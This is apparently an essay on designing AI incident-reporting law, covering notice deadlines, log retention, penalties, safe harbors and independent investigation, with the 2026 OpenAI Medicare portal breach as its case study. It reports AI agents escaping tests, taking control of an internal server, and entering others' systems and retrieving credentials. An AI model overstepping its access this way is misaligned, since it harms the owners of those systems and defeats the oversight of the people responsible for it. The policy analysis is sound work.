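The research group GovAI recommended seven changes to AI reporting rules in September 2026. The table's right-hand column adds a problem from that year, or a gap in current practice, that each change would address.

| GovAI's recommendation | Problem it would address |
|---|---|
| Make reports of near misses mandatory | State laws mostly require death, injury or a catastrophe |
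| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The Medicare breach came from an agent OpenAI used internally |
| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI's outside reviewers covered a limited period by agreement with the company |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent acted | OpenAI apparently did not recognize its own agents' activity on RubyGems |
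| Specify what data developers must keep | Companies rarely save the text a model was processing when it acted |
| Pilot safe harbors for candid, early reports | The White House gave Anthropic no credit for coming forward |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share lessons | OpenAI resumed its tests two days after finding that agents controlled an internal server |

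The second change may be the most important, because the others achieve little if the law does not cover a developer's own systems. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) proposes a legally required system modeled partly on those in nuclear power and aviation, but it is designed for incidents after deployment. A rule limited to released products would miss most of the cases in which agents escaped from tests.

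### The first notice

A useful first notice could fit on one page. It would state when the AI acted, whose systems it touched, what the company knows and does not know, whether the activity has stopped, and which engineer can answer questions. It would not have to explain the cause. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI has said that it waited to tell Australian agencies about its agents so it could give them a detailed account after its investigation, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A rule that explicitly accepts incomplete notices removes that reason for waiting.

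The government also has to name a contact, such as a duty officer with a phone number, who would tell both the affected agency and the officials coordinating the national response. OpenAI notified two Australian agencies on 10 September, a third on 18 September and a fourth on 24 September. A single contact for all four would have seen sooner that the Medicare portal was part of a pattern. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), an industry paper, likewise stresses timely notice to the right people.

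It is harder to decide whether that contact should work for a regulator. Wei and Heim, who studied reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries, treat this as one of the main design choices. A body without enforcement powers may receive more reports, as NASA does, but it cannot order a system offline. Notice of an intrusion that may still be under way should go to someone who can act. A separate body could collect reports of near misses.

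Early notices will sometimes be wrong, as OpenAI's was. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI said a review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. In its public account later that month, as Bot Mutiny summarizes it, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may well have told the agency in between, but an official who relied on the email alone would have had no reason to replace those credentials.

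The state laws give companies a right to amend a report, but companies should have to correct a material error within, say, 72 hours of learning about it, and should pay no penalty for an honest error they correct on time. Regulators would also get better information if the form had separate spaces for "we checked and found nothing" and "we have not checked". A company can write "we have no evidence" in either case, though the two mean very different things to the victim.

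### When the deadline should start

A deadline that runs from detection never starts for a company that doesn't look for incidents. The environmental policy partly addresses this by giving the full discount only to companies that went looking. An AI law could likewise give the largest discount for incidents that the developer's own monitors or reviews found.

The definition of detection also matters, because California's trigger may let a slow investigation postpone the deadline. But if every odd network alert started the reporting period, developers would send many meaningless notices. The environmental agency's test is a reasonable compromise. Under it, the period would start when any employee or on-call contractor had good reason to believe that an incident might have occurred, even if the company did not yet know whose agent was involved.

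A company could still choose not to read its records, so the law should also limit how long agent activity can go unreviewed. Developers would then have to search their records, not just report what they happened to find. Because the law would require some searches, legislators should not copy the environmental policy's exclusion for violations found through required searches.

None of this works unless developers keep their records. If OpenAI and Anthropic had deleted their logs after 30 days, they might never have found the Medicare breach or the false homicide tip. Keeping logs for at least a year would be safer, with an immediate ban on deleting anything related to a suspected incident.

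Besides logs of what the agent did, Sidhu and colleagues recommend keeping records of the organizational context, including who approved a change, which safeguards the company had documented and how staff passed warnings upward. Such records would have preserved, for example, the advice of OpenAI's on-call staff on 27 June. Sidhu and colleagues also point out that keeping logs for a long time puts users' privacy at risk when the logs contain their data. That risk is lower for logs of a company's own tests, where most of the intrusions of 2026 began.

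### Penalties for omissions and late reports

Concealment has to leave a company worse off than reporting does, but neither the GDPR nor the state AI laws set a separate, higher penalty scale for omitting a material fact. An AI law could set one, for instance by making the maximum penalty for a knowing omission several times the maximum for the incident itself. The higher penalty should apply only to facts that someone at the company knew when it filed the report. A developer that signs a list of what it knew on each date would find it harder to plead ignorance later, but the list would also help it prove that it did not know a fact when it filed.

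Penalties for lateness need more care, because a company that has missed a deadline still has to decide whether to come forward. Suppose concealment has a 30% chance of being discovered and would then cost the company $5 million, for an expected cost of $1.5 million. A late fee of $100,000 a day would reach that amount on the fifteenth day, after which confessing would be more expensive than staying quiet. OpenAI's email to Australia would have been 26 days late under a 72-hour rule, so with that fee OpenAI would have had a reason never to send it. Late fees should therefore stop rising well before they reach the expected cost of silence.

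High maximum penalties also have little effect if a company cannot or will not pay. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests something like a bond, in which developers pay money in advance and get it back gradually as long as they take part in good faith. The regulator would already hold the money and would not have to win it in court, but someone would still have to judge good faith, and developers would want a right of appeal.

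### What a safe harbor should protect

The usual objection to safe harbors is that they excuse negligence. A careless developer could release an unsafe agent, report the damage within 72 hours and face no consequences. Excluding negligence from the safe harbor might address this objection, but lawyers would then advise companies to delay reporting, because a company rarely knows within 72 hours whether a court will call its conduct negligent and therefore whether its report will be used against it.

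Legislators should separate two kinds of protection. The first limits how officials may use the report, and it should cover every company that reports honestly, even a careless one. The second reduces the penalty for the incident, and legislators can deny it to companies that ignored earlier warnings or repeated the same failure. A negligent company can then face the full penalty for the incident without being worse off for reporting it. Neither protection should stop a regulator from ordering a dangerous system offline.

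Australia may adopt something close to the first kind. Its Cyber Security Act limits how the government can use information that companies share with it (Protiviti, 2025). Officials can use what a company volunteers when responding to an incident, but generally not to build a civil or regulatory case against the company. The company does not gain immunity, because a regulator can still obtain the same facts by other means. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), an official review after the Medicare breach recommended exploring similar protections for AI developers that report incidents and near misses.

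The same review recommended exploring a "failure to prevent" offense for companies that fail to take reasonable steps and whose models then do harm. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, supports criminal liability because he thinks it is almost impossible to fine these companies enough. But a new crime would make honest reports riskier for the companies that file them, and limits on how officials use those reports may not reassure a company that expects police to gather the same facts independently. Legislators could reduce this deterrent to reporting by making a company's record of reporting near misses count as evidence that it took reasonable steps.

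Lawsuits remain the largest cost, and victims can still sue whatever a regulator promises. IAPS proposes shielding companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. A full shield would be unfair to victims with real losses, but a narrower one could help a great deal. In the earlier example of a $10 million lawsuit, the fine for concealment had to exceed $14 million to make reporting cheaper than silence. If $4 million of that claim is actual loss and the rest is punitive damages, exempting honest reporters from the punitive part lowers the average cost of reporting to $2.4 million. Silence costs $1.8 million on average before any fine, so the fine then has to exceed only $2 million. The victim can still recover the whole loss and learns who caused it.

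No one knows whether companies would respond, which is a good reason to follow GovAI and start with a pilot. Comparing a developer's reports with an audit of a sample of its logs would be a better test of the pilot than counting reports, which might increase only because incidents had. For example, if the developer had reported 20 of 50 reportable events that auditors found from before the pilot, and 35 of a similar 50 from during it, the share reported would have risen from 40% to 70%.

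### Near misses and small agencies

A broad reporting duty could overwhelm a small office. If five developers each reported 2,000 near misses a year and each report took an hour to read, the office would need about six full-time employees just to read them. European data regulators have had a milder version of this problem, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring notice only of high-risk breaches and extending the deadline to 96 hours.

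One option is to make reporting near misses voluntary. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a similar proposal, with mandatory reports for events such as deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes combining mandatory and voluntary reports with reports from the public. But voluntary reporting works in aviation partly because pilots get a waiver in return. Without a comparable reward, an AI company has little reason to voluntarily report an event that nobody else saw. GovAI is probably right that some duty to report is necessary.

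Developers could meet that duty without filing 10,000 separate reports. They could send an individual notice whenever an agent entered or changed someone else's system, however little harm it did, and report near misses every three months in a table sorted by type. The table should include how many agent runs the company had reviewed, so that a regulator could calculate a rate, as Abraham and colleagues did with miles driven. The regulator could then ask for the full records of a random sample. If the sample contained 500 of 10,000 events, one person could read the records in about a third of a year.

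### Independent investigation and publication

Basic facts about the Medicare breach are still in dispute. Bot Mutiny cites an analysis by The Record, a cybersecurity news site, which found that the portal's own code sent queries to a server open to guests. The files the agent wrote may have been chart images that the portal generates routinely. OpenAI later published a fuller account, saying that its model had run commands and retrieved credentials. Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's logs at that point, so outsiders could not tell which description was more accurate.

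An investigator with access to the logs could probably settle this. In Australia, one could work for the independent Cyber Incident Review Board, which the Australian Government (2024) established in its Cyber Security Act. The Act includes a section on whether others can use in court what an organization gives the board. Under a related American rule, plaintiffs suing for damages cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's crash reports as evidence. Witnesses have less reason to withhold information from an investigator whose purpose is to find the cause.

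An Australian parliamentary committee went further and recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). These experts might notice when a report is missing, which is hard for an outside board to do. But after a few years with the same colleagues, they may adopt the company's view of what is worth reporting. Short postings would help, as would the safe harbors for outside evaluators that Bommasani and colleagues recommend, since independent researchers made several of the discoveries of 2026.

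Publishing an account too early can help attackers, as it might have done before Services Australia repaired its portal. The law could keep a notice confidential until the victim has fixed the weakness or a deadline, such as 90 days, has passed, and then require publication. The deadline matters because a victim may also prefer silence, especially a government agency that failed to notice an intruder.

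### The Medicare breach under a 72-hour rule

Suppose a law had required OpenAI, after detecting the breach, to notify a named Australian contact within 72 hours and send a full report within 15 days. According to Information Age, OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August. If it detected the breach that day, the notice would have been due on 15 August and the report on 27 August.

The table assumes that the agency would have needed as long to confirm the flaw and alert others as it did in September.

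| Step | What happened | Under the rule | Days gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government receives notice | 10 September | 15 August | 26 |
| Responsible staff read it | 11 September | 15 August | 27 |
| Agency confirms the flaw | 15 September | About 19 August | 27 |
| Prime minister's office learns of it | 19 September | 15 to 23 August | 27 to 35 |
| Government gets a detailed account | 22 September | 27 August | 26 |

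How soon the news would have reached the prime minister's office depends on who the contact is. A contact at Services Australia might have taken eight days to pass it on, as the agency did in September. A national coordinator could have done it the same day. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's official review, *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found that existing procedures suited malicious attacks and that officials did not consider the wider implications early because they were unsure how novel the incident was. The deadline would also have fallen on a Saturday, so the contact would have needed weekend cover.

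On 15 August, the Australian government would have known that an OpenAI model had entered a Medicare website in June and that the company was still working out what it had read or changed. The government could then have taken the site offline, saved the server's own records and asked whether other agencies had noticed anything. The acting prime minister, Richard Marles, could also have asked Sam Altman about the incident when they met in early September, where Marles says Altman did not raise it.

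By 27 August, Canberra should have had the list of files, the method of entry and the agent's logs. It might also have received a wrong statement about credentials, since OpenAI was still making that statement two weeks later. The duty to correct would have required OpenAI to fix the statement, but only after it discovered the mistake.

The rule would have cut the time between breach and notice from 83 days to 57. OpenAI took 54 of those days to find the breach, and the rule would not have shortened that delay, the longest one. The prime minister would probably still have called the wait far too long. If OpenAI had noticed the breach before 12 August, the notice would have been due sooner, but only its own alert records could prove that it had.

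A 14-day limit on unreviewed agent activity would have done more. OpenAI would have had to examine the run by 3 July and notify Australia by 6 July, five days before the main intrusion into Hugging Face began. That assumes its reviewers would have recognized the breach. OpenAI eventually found the breach among billions of runs. No staff could read that many in two weeks, so software would have to do most of the searching, and it would miss some breaches.

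Australia has not yet settled its reporting rule. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the country will create a regulator and require AI companies to report hacks, but the review recommends only that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reports. Jason Kwon of OpenAI has told parliament that the company would support a mandatory framework, but he said this before anyone had settled the deadline, what would trigger a report, or the penalty for leaving something out.
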